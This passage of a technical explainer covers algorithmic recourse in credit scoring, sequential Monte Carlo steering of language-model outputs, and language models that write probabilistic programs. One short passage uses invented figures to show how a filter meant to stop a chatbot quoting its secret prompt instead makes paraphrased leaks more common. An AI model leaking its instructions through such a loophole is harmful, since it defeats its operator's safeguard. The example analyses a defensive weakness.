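where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

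They tried the search on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With plain squared distances, one answer required an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. The distance above gave more realistic answers. For one Black student, the network would have predicted an average grade if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. Nobody can act on an answer that requires a different race, but it is evidence that the network uses race, and the student could cite it when contesting the decision. An answer that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the prediction.

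The search treats each feature as if it could change without affecting the others. Wachter and colleagues chose this assumption because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also wanted people to be able to check their records for mistakes, and the assumption is reasonable for that purpose, since correcting a mistyped salary doesn't alter the applicant's savings.

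European law partly motivated the work of Wachter and colleagues. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a non-binding recital, and the researchers concluded that no binding right to one existed. Neither passage addresses how an applicant's circumstances affect one another. The researchers were writing before the regulation took effect in 2018, and courts and legislators have since returned to automated decisions, so the analysis does not settle what a lender must tell an applicant today.

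### What a pay rise does to savings

Changing one's finances is different from correcting a record, because one change can cause others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate this with a bank that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000.

An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, for a total of 200,000. Changing one feature alone would take either $25,000 more salary (33%) or $5,000 more savings (20%). But suppose that people hoping to buy a home put aside 30% of their salary, so that

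savings = 0.3 × salary + u.

Here u is a personal term, covering whatever makes this applicant save more or less than others on the same pay. We can work out what would have happened with a salary of $85,000 in three steps:

1. Infer the personal term from the facts (abduction). Savings of 25,000 = 0.3 × 75,000 + u, so u = 2,500.
2. Change the equation for the feature the applicant acts on (action). Set salary to 85,000 and leave the savings equation alone.
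3. Recompute everything downstream (prediction). Savings are now 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

A raise of 13.3% would be enough for the bank to approve the loan. Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the total, 1 directly and 1.5 through savings.

Inferring u makes the answer specific to this applicant. A typical person on $85,000 has a personal term of zero and savings of only $25,500. That person's total is 212,500, so the bank would refuse the loan.

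The modeller also has to decide what kind of change an action makes. Suppose the applicant borrows $2,500 from family. If this adds to savings and the applicant keeps putting money aside as usual, a $5,000 raise is enough to get the loan. If we instead fix savings at $27,500, as do(x) would, savings no longer rise with salary and the raise has to be $12,500. Karimi and colleagues think the additive version is more realistic here.

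They also applied their method to German credit records. The bank's model had classified a 32-year-old man as a risky borrower for a $1,938 loan over 24 months. Under the nearest-point search, he would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would have to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would shorten the repayment period to a predicted 22 months. By their measure, which divides each change by the feature's range, the second plan would take 42% less effort.

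The causal method was bound to do at least as well in this comparison, because Karimi and colleagues prove that, if the causal model is right, the easiest set of actions never takes more effort than the actions from a nearest-point search. They obtained the equations for the German data by linear regression, so hidden confounding could make the equations wrong. Many applicants would also disagree with the measure of effort, which rates saving $5,000 as about twice as hard as getting the $10,000 raise.

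### When the equations are uncertain

A real bank would not know that people save 30% of a raise. If this applicant saved only 10% of it, the $10,000 raise would bring the total to 215,000, and the bank would refuse again. Suppose our uncertainty about that share is a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (invented numbers). We can then attach a probability to each piece of advice:

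| Raise | Share of the raise the applicant must save | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 30% | 50% |
| $12,500 | 20% | 84% |
| $14,900 | 13.6% | 95% |
| $25,000 | 0% | 99.9% |

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, extend this to equations of unknown shape. They put a Gaussian process prior on each equation and recommend the cheapest action that satisfies

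average score − γ × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5,

where 0.5 is the threshold for approval. A larger γ gives safer but more demanding advice.

They also prove that no amount or type of data can turn this probability into a guarantee. Unless the action affects no other feature, guaranteeing success generally requires knowing the true equations. In an invented example, half the people earning $75,000 have $25,000 in savings and half have $28,000. Among people earning $85,000, half have $26,000 and half have $30,000. A raise might take people with $25,000 to $26,000 and those with $28,000 to $30,000, in which case the bank refuses our applicant. Or it might take the first group to $30,000 and the second down to $26,000, in which case the applicant gets the loan. An experiment that assigned salaries at random and then measured savings would give the same results either way. Following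 the same people before and after a raise would help, but only if nothing else about them changed in the meantime.

Karimi and colleagues tested their methods in a simulated loan market with seven features, including education, income and savings. They counted advice as successful if it led to approval under the true equations.

| Equations behind the advice | Success, logistic regression | Success, neural network | Success, random forest | Average cost, logistic regression |
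|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| One fitted linear model | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

The first three columns of results are for different scoring models, and the cost is the size of the change relative to each feature's range. The linear model recommended changes only slightly smaller than the correct ones, but they usually failed. This is probably because the method recommends the smallest change that reaches the threshold, so a small error in the wrong direction leads to a refusal. The Gaussian processes leave a margin for error. Averaging over similar people needs no assumption about the shape of the equations, but it requires larger changes because the advice must work for a whole group.

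All the methods had the correct causal graph, and the simulation had no hidden confounders. Real lenders may have neither advantage. For example, wealthy parents may help their children into well-paid jobs and top up their savings. From its records, the bank would then overestimate how much a raise adds to savings, and its advice would fail more often than the stated probability suggests.

### Models with definite answers to what-if questions

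A bank could instead design its scoring model so that the unknown equations don't matter. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that agree on the observed data must give the same answer. Let T be the features a model uses and W the features the question changes. They prove that the answer is definite if and only if

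T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W),

where ND(W) contains every feature that W does not affect.

In the loan example, the bank can't determine from a model that uses salary and savings what would have happened with a higher salary, because savings depend on salary. It could if the model used salary and age instead. If the question is only about savings, the bank can keep savings in the model, because savings don't affect salary here. To apply the rule, the bank has to know what each feature affects, but it doesn't need the equations or the rest of the causal graph.

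When a model passes this test, we can answer the question by changing the feature and leaving the other inputs alone, as Wachter and colleagues' search does. We can therefore also use the rule to identify when their simplifying assumption is harmless.

Hwang and colleagues prove that a neural network working directly from an image never passes this test, because the image depends on every feature in it. Models that first identify features such as a smile and then use all of them can also fail. In one example, two models fit the same data on faces, but one gives a 30% probability that a person would still be rated attractive without smiling, and the other gives 50%. The results differ because the models represent the effect of smiling on the cheekbones differently.

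Getting a definite answer usually means accepting less accurate predictions. Hwang and colleagues tested this on pictures of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top, in which the digit influenced whether the bar appeared. The most accurate model used the digit, the colour and the bar, but its answers about changing the digit were far from the truth. A model that left out the bar got those answers right but predicted less accurately.

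They did not test lending, where the sacrifice could be serious. A bank that ignores savings can tell every applicant exactly what salary they need, but it will refuse some people with modest pay who have enough savings to repay the loan. Earning that salary also only ensures a high enough score from the bank, not that the applicant would repay.

### Raising the score without improving repayment

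König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, which changes the model's decision, from improvement, which changes the actual outcome the model predicts. Their example is a hospital that uses symptoms to decide which visitors probably have Covid. Cough drops might get an infected visitor let in, but they would not cure the infection. A method that aims only to change the decision could still recommend them, even with a perfect causal model of the symptoms.

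Their method instead looks for the cheapest action a for which

P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x_before) ≥ γ,

where Y is the real outcome, such as being able to repay, and γ is a probability the user chooses. Only actions on causes of Y can qualify.

The distinction matters to applicants because lenders retrain their models. Suppose a bank accepts groups in which at least 85% of borrowers repay (all numbers are invented). The repayment rate is 90% among 1,000 customers with several credit cards and 70% among people with one card. The bank advises rejected applicants to open more cards. A thousand of them do so but become no better at managing money, so repayment among people with several cards falls to 80%, and the retrained model refuses them all, including the original customers. The advice stops working once about 333 people have followed it. If the bank had recommended something that actually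 raised repayment to 90%, such as paying off debts, the new model would still accept everyone who did it.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) sets a formal requirement that if following the advice gets an applicant accepted by the original model, the updated model must accept them too, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. König and colleagues point out that a bank could promise to honour its old advice, but if the advice does not improve repayment, the promise commits the bank to wrong decisions. Without a promise, applicants may put in a lot of effort and still be refused.

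Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, model the repeated cycle of advice and retraining. They assume a linear score with weights w and recommend the action

a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w,

where C describes the costs of different actions, G describes how a change in one feature affects the others, and κ controls how strongly people respond. They prove that retraining settles down if κ is small enough. In tests on semi-synthetic and real credit data, models that allowed for causal effects gave people less incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. But x does not appear in the formula, so every applicant gets the same advice. That makes the mathematics manageable at the cost of the personal answer that applicants wanted.

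Advice aimed at improvement also needs a causal model of repayment, which is harder to estimate than a model of savings because a bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is a failure of overlap, like the one for asthmatic patients treated at home, and it affects exactly the people who need the advice. König and colleagues found that, given correct causal knowledge, their method led to both acceptance and improvement in synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

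### Evidence from applicants and lenders

Lenders may have their own reasons for offering recourse. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites Apple's credit card as an existing example and analyses a lender that can accept applicants, refuse them or set them a task to complete first. Recourse gives some people the lender would have refused a way to get credit. But others, whom it would have accepted immediately, now have to do extra work first, so they can end up worse off even when the advice is sound.

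*GAM Coach* (2023) reports an online study in which 41 American crowdworkers used an interactive tool to find recourse plans, with data from the lending website LendingClub. The study examined what makes a plan satisfactory and how people find one they like. The tool addresses the problem with Karimi and colleagues' measure of effort by letting users say whether a raise or more savings would be easier. According to *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), the participants liked being able to ask what-if questions, but some counterintuitive plans confused them.

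A plan that meets the requirements may still be impossible for the applicant to carry out, or the bank may no longer honour it. In a February talk, *Explainability of Neural Networks in STEM fields*, Grosse-Wentrup (2026) still listed meaningful recourse among the field's main challenges. A lender could test the causal methods directly by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive either causal or nearest-point advice, then comparing how many in each group later got a loan and repaid it.

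## Constraining a language model's output by probabilistic inference

A recourse search looks for the accepted application closest to the one a person made. Programmers who use language models often have a similar problem. They want an output close to what the model would otherwise write, but it must also pass a check. For example, a database must be able to run a generated query, or a generated formula must describe a molecule that could exist. Putting the rule in the prompt is not enough, because the model's output sometimes still breaks it.

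A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability p(x) of a whole text x. We can therefore treat the model as a prior over texts and the rule as a likelihood. If Φ(x) is 1 for texts that satisfy the rule and 0 for all others, the posterior is

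g(x) = p(x) Φ(x) / Z,

where Z is the total probability of the texts that satisfy the rule. If one valid text was twice as probable as another before, it still is. Φ can also take other non-negative values, for rules that a text can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

### Why blocking forbidden tokens distorts the result

The usual way to enforce a rule is to block, at each step, every token that would immediately break it, and draw from the rest. Suppose a model starts its output with "a" 90% of the time and with "b" 10% of the time (an invented example). A valid ending follows "a" with probability 0.01 and "b" with probability 0.9. Neither first token breaks the rule, so blocking has no effect on the first choice, and 90% of outputs start with "a". The software then has to block 99% of what the model would have written next. The posterior is very different:

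P(a | valid) = 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009 / 0.099 = 9%.

We could get this right by letting the model generate freely and discarding every output that breaks the rule. In this example, we would keep a fraction Z = 9.9% of the outputs. For a long program with a strict rule, Z may be so small that finding an output that follows the rule would take too long.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a real model, which had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. With token blocking, one attempt began "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and could not finish the word, because "mortg" already has five letters. The posterior gives less weight to openings that lead to such dead ends. With the method described below, the same model wrote "it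 will buy $100B in debt per month" and continued sensibly.

Another common method, beam search, keeps several partial texts and looks for the single most probable complete one. Lew and colleagues found that a thorough beam search continues "The Fed says" with just "no". That continuation has a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but each longer one is even less probable because the probability is divided among so many of them.

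### Sequential Monte Carlo step by step

Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the posterior by working on several partial texts at once. In the version that Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, each text starts empty with a weight of 1, and the software repeats three steps until every text is complete:

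1. Extend. For each text, block the tokens that break the rule and draw the next token from the rest.
2. Reweight. Multiply the text's weight by L, the share of the model's probability that belonged to the allowed tokens. A text loses weight if the software had to block most of what the model wanted to write.
3. Resample. Draw a new set of texts from the current ones, with chances proportional to their weights, and give each the average weight. Promising texts usually get several copies, while poor ones tend to disappear.

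Suppose we run this on the invented example with ten texts, and nine happen to start with "a" and one with "b". The rule blocks nothing at the first token, so all the weights stay at 1. At the second token, L is 0.01 after "a" and 0.9 after "b".

| First token | Texts | Weight of each | Share of total weight | Average copies after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 0.01 | 9% | 0.9 |
| b | 1 | 0.9 | 91% | 9.1 |

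The shares match the posterior, and the average weight is 0.099, which equals Z. In a longer text, the copies that start with "b" would now continue in different ways, so most of the remaining computation would go to openings that can succeed. Loula and colleagues resample only when the weights are very unequal, because resampling also reduces variety.

This run happened to include a "b", but in 35% of runs all ten texts would start with "a", and reweighting cannot add an opening that was never sampled. The next table averages over all possible runs, assuming that the software outputs one text drawn according to the final weights. Its last column is the KL divergence, Σ q(x) log(q(x) / g(x)), a standard measure of how far the output distribution q is from the posterior g.

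| Method | Outputs that start with "a" | KL divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Token blocking | 90% | 1.84 |
| Ten weighted texts | 39% | 0.33 |
| Fifty weighted texts | 11% | 0.003 |
| Exact posterior | 9% | 0 |

### Cheap and expensive checks

The extend step needs a verdict on every possible next token, and a typical model has tens of thousands of them. Software can check a grammar that quickly, but it can't run a program or simulate a robot tens of thousands of times per token. Loula and colleagues therefore split the rule in two. Cheap checks decide which tokens to block, while expensive checks run only on the texts that the software has actually extended. The full update to a text's weight w is

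w ← w × L × Φ_exp(new text) / Φ_exp(old text),

where Φ_exp is the result of the expensive checks. If it drops to 0, the text dies at the next resampling.

One of their examples is a database with a table of singers and a table of concerts. Only the table of singers has a column called `singer_id`, and neither table has a column called `song_id`.

| Query | Grammar (cheap) | Columns belong to the table (expensive) |
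|---|---|---|
| `SELECT song_id FROM singer` | Fails | Fails |
| `SELECT singer_id FROM concert` | Passes | Fails |
| `SELECT singer_id FROM singer` | Passes | Passes |

A computationally intensive check must not reject a partial text that a later addition could make valid. Nobody can tell whether `SELECT singer_id` is a mistake until the query names a table, so the software waits until that part of the query is complete before running the check. For Python, it waits until the end of a statement.

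### Writing the rule as a program

Lew and colleagues built this method into LLaMPPL, a probabilistic programming library for Meta's LLaMA language models. A user writes one step of text generation as ordinary Python, with special commands for random choices and conditions. The rule about short words looks roughly like this:

```
def step(self):
    token = self.sample(self.transformer(self.text))
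    self.text += token
    self.condition(longest_word(self.text) <= 5)
```

Here `transformer` returns the model's probabilities for the next token, `sample` draws from them and `condition` enforces the rule. Sequential Monte Carlo then runs without further instructions. The user can change the rule by editing the last line. A third command, `observe`, scores a text by its probability under a given distribution. A program can use it to look for a continuation that suits both of two prompts, or to fill the gaps in a sentence whose other words are fixed.

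The library also stores the model's internal calculations for each opening and reuses them for texts that share it. Lew and colleagues say the total computation is close to that of beam search. Loula and colleagues built on this work and released their own code as GenLM Control.

### Tests in four domains

Loula and colleagues compared the full method with six alternatives on four tasks:

- **Goals:** turn an English description of how some blocks should end up into a formal planning language. The expensive check simulates a plan known to be correct and tests whether the result meets the stated goal.
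- **Molecules:** write a new drug-like molecule in a standard text notation, given 20 examples. The expensive check looks for impossible chemical bonds.
- **Python:** solve data-science problems. The expensive check runs the unfinished program on a test case and looks for errors.
- **SQL:** turn questions into database queries, with the column check described above.

The experiments used a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for three tasks and one with 70 billion for Python. Each weighted method worked on ten texts at a time. The molecule column shows a drug-likeness score from 0 to 1, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

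| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.3% | 0.132 | 21.3% | 53.1% |
| Token blocking | 8.6% | 0.189 | – | 55.9% |
| Blocking and weights | 8.3% | 0.228 | – | 59.7% |
| Blocking, weights and resampling | 40.1% | 0.205 | – | 59.6% |
| Blocking and expensive check | 28.9% | 0.392 | – | 58.1% |
| Blocking, weights and expensive check | 25.7% | 0.404 | 34.6% | 61.8% |
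| Everything (sequential Monte Carlo) | 41.9% | 0.577 | 40.7% | 62.0% |

The Python column has gaps because the model already wrote grammatical Python, so there was nothing to block and no blocking to correct for.

Correcting the distortion from token blocking mattered less than the invented example might suggest. It raised the SQL score by about four points, with or without the computationally heavy check, and made no significant difference to the score for goals. Loula and colleagues suspect that the distortion is milder in formal languages than in ordinary prose. The computationally heavy checks helped much more on every task except SQL. Resampling added another 16 points for goals and 6 for Python, and raised the molecule score by 0.17. It also saves computation by dropping failing texts early. On molecules, Python and SQL, the full method with five texts did about as well as, or better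 than, the version without resampling did with fifty.

The most striking claim is that small models beat models more than eight times larger. With the full method, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 12.5% on goals and 0.517 on molecules, beating the 8-billion model both alone and with token blocking. On Python, the 8-billion model with the full method scored 28.5%, against 21.3% for the 70-billion model alone. On SQL, the smaller model scored 34.8%, against 53.1% for the larger one. However, the larger models in these comparisons did not have the computationally intensive checks. With the same checks, they were well ahead again, as the last row of the table shows. The result is good evidence that a check can provide information a small model lacks, but model size still matters.

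The 70-billion-parameter model with the full method also outperformed Codex-002, an OpenAI coding model that Loula and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gains may differ in size for much stronger models.

The slower checks took an average of 0.3 milliseconds per token for molecules, 7 for Python, 11 for goals and 31 for SQL, so checking a 100-token SQL query takes about three seconds. Loula and colleagues call this overhead minimal, but the comparison excludes the larger overhead of generating ten texts instead of one.

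### Does accuracy come from getting closer to the posterior?

Loula and colleagues argue that the method works because its outputs are closer to the posterior. To test this, they chose one typical problem from each domain, ran each method 100 times and used the average weights to estimate each method's KL divergence from the posterior, up to a constant shared by all methods. In all four domains, the method that used the computationally intensive check without correcting for token blocking was significantly further from the posterior than the methods that made the correction. The correction reduced the divergence most on SQL, where it also improved accuracy most.

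The link is less clear for resampling. It brought outputs significantly closer to the posterior for goals and Python, but not for molecules, where it had a large effect on the score. With only one problem per domain, this mismatch may be due to an unlucky choice of problem. The goals scores are also hard to explain. Blocking and weights aim at the same posterior with or without resampling, so the two scores should converge as the number of texts grows. But with fifty texts, the score was 6.9% without resampling and 59.5% with it. Fifty texts may still be far too few without resampling, but the score without it had fallen slightly as the number of texts rose from five.

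Getting closer to the posterior can help only if, among answers that pass the checks, the model tends to give higher probability to the correct ones. Comparing each answer's share of the final weight with its score tests this. For the full method, the correlation was 0.83 for molecules, 0.81 for SQL and 0.79 for goals, so someone without the right answers could use the weights as a rough guide to confidence. The correlation for goals is higher than a real user would get, because the check used a correct plan, which a real user would not have. For Python the correlation was only 0.37, probably because a program that runs without errors can still compute the wrong thing.

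### Workflows with several model calls

Many applications call a language model repeatedly, for example to plan a program, write it and review it. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) presents a probabilistic programming language for such workflows. Each model call counts as a random choice, and a command called `factor` raises or lowers the score of the current run. The user writes the workflow once and then chooses whether to combine several runs by majority vote, by weighting complete runs, or by sequential Monte Carlo, which can abandon a run with a bad plan before the model writes any code.

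One example task was to write a function for the nth centred hexagonal number, which is 1 + 3n(n − 1). Four of the five runs used n + 1 instead of n − 1, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong formula. The workflow also had the model judge each plan and ran a program that looks for suspicious code. The scores from these two checks gave the one correct answer a posterior probability of 99.99%.

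Mandel and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per problem. The gains were often large for weak models and negligible for strong ones, and sometimes the method did harm. A selection:

| Model and benchmark | One run | Majority vote | Weighted runs | Sequential Monte Carlo | At least one of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4 Small, basic Python | 69.7% | 69.7% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
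| Llama 4 Maverick, school maths | 95.3% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, competition code | 30.3% | 19.5% | 36.1% | 35.8% | 48.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, competition code | 20.8% | 12.5% | 8.0% | 15.9% | 40.2% |

In the last row, the five runs included a correct program for 40% of the problems, but a wrong one usually received more weight. Much of the score came from asking the model whether its own work was correct, and a model that can't solve a problem may not recognise a solution either. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that steering is limited by the quality of the information in the factors.

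A proof assistant gives much better information, because it checks every step of a mathematical proof. Mandel and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write proofs for 244 school-level and olympiad problems in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). After each failed attempt, the model received the errors and tried to repair the proof. Every method had the same budget of a million tokens per problem, which makes this a fairer test than comparing ten texts with one. A single run that kept repairing its proof solved 73 problems on average. Forty independent runs solved 88, and forty runs steered by sequential Monte Carlo according to the number of errors solved 95. With five runs, steering added only two problems, which is within the variation between repeated experiments.

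### Reusing the probabilities a model has already computed

*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find extra candidates without running the model again. When a model writes a program to solve a problem, it computes probabilities for every token and normally discards them. The method keeps these probabilities and turns the digits and operators in the finished program back into random choices.

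Their example is a request to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime. The model wrongly writes `return 0 + 2`. The saved probabilities for the position of the 0 also cover the other digits, so the program becomes `return X + 2`, where X is a random digit. Drawing X again takes almost no computing time and may give 2, which is correct.

On school maths problems, adding five such variants to a single program from the model raised accuracy from 24.9% to 28.5% for the smallest of three models and from 82.7% to 84.8% for the largest. With enough variants, eight programs did as well as twenty without variants. But a verifier ran all the candidates and chose the best, so these gains depend on a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

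The variants also do not follow the model's real distribution. Garg and colleagues prove that they would follow it if changing a token never altered the probabilities of later tokens, but this assumption often fails. Suppose a program sets `groups = 3` and later divides by 3. Changing the first 3 to a 4 leaves the second 3 unchanged, although the model would probably have divided by 4 if it had written `groups = 4`.

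### What passing a check guarantees

If an exact check runs on the complete text, every text that keeps a positive weight satisfies the rule, however few texts the software used. But the texts may all fail, and then the software returns nothing. Getting the probabilities right is harder. Loula and colleagues note that, with weighting alone, the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the posterior and the distribution the texts are drawn from. Even in the invented example with two openings, ten texts gave a poor approximation.

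Satisfying the rule does not make an output true or useful. The grammar and column checks for SQL are both exact, but the full method put only 62% of its weight on queries that returned the right results. For example, `SELECT singer_id FROM singer` passes both checks but is the wrong answer to a request for the singers' names. Similarly, a molecule can have valid bonds and a high drug-likeness score and still be poisonous.

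Conditioning can also make answers that exploit a loophole more common. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep the prompt secret, and its rule rejects any answer that contains the prompt's exact words. Without the rule, let 95% of answers to a question designed to extract the prompt quote it, 1% paraphrase it and 4% refuse to reveal it (invented figures). The rule removes the quotations, so Z is 5% and paraphrases rise from 1% to 20% of answers. This is the exact posterior, so more computation would not reduce the share of paraphrases. The company can find the gap by reading its rule and add a check for paraphrases, but it cannot read the language model's prior in the same way.

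## Language models that write probabilistic programs

A language model can write out part of its prior knowledge as a probabilistic program, which people can read even though they cannot read the model's prior directly. For example, to predict who will win a tug-of-war after one athlete has hurt a shoulder, the model can list what probably matters, such as strength, effort and the injury, and turn those assumptions into a short program. This is the work the modeller did in the hospital example. A general inference algorithm then computes the answer from the program using the rules of probability.

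Using a language model to write programs is attractive because a hand-written model can only use the variables its author thought of. The hospital program has no variable for supplies, so it can't account for a ward running out of the drug. A language model could write a new program that includes this variable.

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) call a system of this kind a Model Synthesis Architecture and offer it as a theory of how people think. Reasoning with everything one knows would take too long, so in their theory people build a small mental model for each question and reason consistently within it.

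### From a sentence to a forecast

Their system combines the language model Llama-3.1-70B with WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language based on JavaScript. The input is a short story about a sports tournament, with some background, a few results and eight questions. In one tug-of-war story, a commentator adds that Kay beat Avery in the first match but pulled a shoulder muscle, which limited Kay's pulling from then on. The system deals with this in five stages:

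1. **Parse.** The language model translates each sentence into a line of code. Kay's sentence becomes a condition that Kay pulled a muscle in match 1 and beat Avery in match 1. The functions in that line do not exist yet.
2. **Retrieve background.** The language model writes down, in English, whatever it considers relevant: athletes differ in strength, stronger ones tend to try harder, shoulder injuries are rare, and an injury weakens an athlete in later matches.
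3. **Draft a dependency graph.** It lists each quantity along with the quantities it depends on. Pulling force depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries. The language model produces eight versions of the background and graph together, scores them and keeps the best.
4. **Write the program.** It defines every function that the parsed sentences need.
5. **Infer.** WebPPL runs the program many times and discards the runs that contradict the story, as we did by hand with the hospital records.

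Simplified and rewritten in the style of the hospital program, the part about Kay looks like this:

```
def pulled_muscle(athlete, match):
    return flip(0.05)

def pull(athlete, match):
    force = strength(athlete)
    if injured_before(athlete, match):
        force = 0.7 * force
    return force * effort(athlete, match) / 100

condition(pulled_muscle("Kay", 1) and beat("Kay", "Avery", 1))
```

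The real program stores each random value after drawing it, so Kay has the same strength in every match. The 5% chance of injury and the factor of 0.7 are the language model's guesses and aren't based on any data about shoulders.

We can compute a posterior by hand if we assume that each athlete's strength is equally likely to be 60, 80 or 100 (invented numbers) and that everyone always pulls with full effort. Kay wins the first match in three of the nine equally likely combinations of strengths.

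| Kay's strength | Avery's strength | Kay's force after the injury | Winner of a rematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 56 | Avery |
| 100 | 60 | 70 | Kay |
| 100 | 80 | 70 | Avery |

Kay therefore has a one-in-three chance of winning a rematch. The win also raises the estimate of Kay's strength from 80 to 93, even though Kay would probably lose a rematch. Conditioning keeps only one run in 60, because the injury happens in 5% of runs and Kay wins a third of those. To save time, Wong and colleagues halved the number of samples for stories like this one, which have added details.

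### Three experiments with people

Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with human judgments about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The experiments differed in how much the participants had to work out for themselves.

| Experiment | Background in the story | Stories | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full account of how strength, effort or shooting accuracy decide a result | 18 | 78 (76 in the supplement) |
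| 2 | Names the main factors without explaining how they combine | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | As in experiment 2, plus a new detail such as an injury or an energy drink | 9 | 20 |

Another 20 people wrote the details for the third experiment, which left out biathlon. Participants answered each question by clicking five times on a scale to show how unsure they were. The questions covered the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in a particular match, and who would win a future match. The researchers had the system write ten programs per story and treated each program as one simulated participant.

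In all three experiments, the programs' average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half, and the spread of answers was similar too. Wong and colleagues also had Llama answer the same questions without a program, either directly or after writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). Both versions did about as well as the programs on biathlon but worse on canoe racing, and the gap was widest for the stories with new details.

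Llama on its own seems to have given too much weight to surprising results. In one canoe story, an athlete's teams repeatedly beat those of a rival and then lost once. People still judged the rival weaker than average, but both versions of Llama rated the rival particularly strong. A program with an explicit prior on strength can attribute a single odd result to low effort that day.

Some of the programs' advantage may come from worked examples in Llama's prompt. When Llama wrote a program for canoe racing, it was shown examples from other sports, including a program for tug-of-war, which has nearly the same causal structure. When it answered directly or with chain-of-thought reasoning, it got only the participants' instructions and the story. Wong and colleagues say the system still needs testing against the latest reasoning models, which would probably answer better on their own and write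 better programs.

The score measures how closely a program matches people's judgments, which may be wrong. The athletes are fictional, so Kay's strength has no true value to compare against. If people wrongly believe that strong athletes try harder, a program that makes the same mistake gets a better score. That is reasonable in a test of how people think, but someone who wanted forecasts would need to check the programs against real matches.

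### Training a language model on the programs' answers

Running a new program for every question is slow, so an alternative is to train a language model to give the program's answer directly. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (June 2026) did this in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using 14,912 invented scenarios with about 60,000 questions. Language models wrote the scenarios and a Pyro program for each, and inference on the programs supplied the answers. The causal foundation models described earlier learned from simulated datasets in much the same way.

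The training target is the whole posterior. If p_k is the program's probability for the answer k, on a scale from 0 to 100, and q_k is the language model's, training minimises

−Σ p_k log q_k,

which is lowest when the two distributions are equal. A second version of the training used only the posterior's average, and it did worse on nearly every measure.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B. On sports stories whose patterns of results were absent from the training data, the R² between Llama's answers and human judgments (the share of variation in one that the other accounts for) rose from 0.509 to 0.775. The programs of Wong and colleagues scored 0.769, so the trained Llama matched human judgments about as well without running a program.

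A model trained only on sports also came closer to the programs' answers on healthcare questions. The two domains are less different than they sound, because the healthcare scenario that Zhang and colleagues print is structured like a sports tournament. Groups of patients "respond better" than other groups in a series of episodes, and the questions ask how a patient ranks and which group would do better next time.

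Seven outside benchmarks are a better test of transfer. The table shows Llama's results on six multiple-choice tests. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. The "rescaled" column shows the untrained model after a standard correction that adjusts its confidence using a single number fitted to each test.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Before, rescaled | After |
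|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.0% | 61.2% | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.2% | 43.2% | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.275 |
| HellaSwag | 63.6% | 66.8% | 0.196 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.6% | 79.6% | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Winogrande | 54.5% | 58.1% | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.094 |
| Bayesian Teaching | 37.8% | 39.3% | 0.467 | – | 0.218 |

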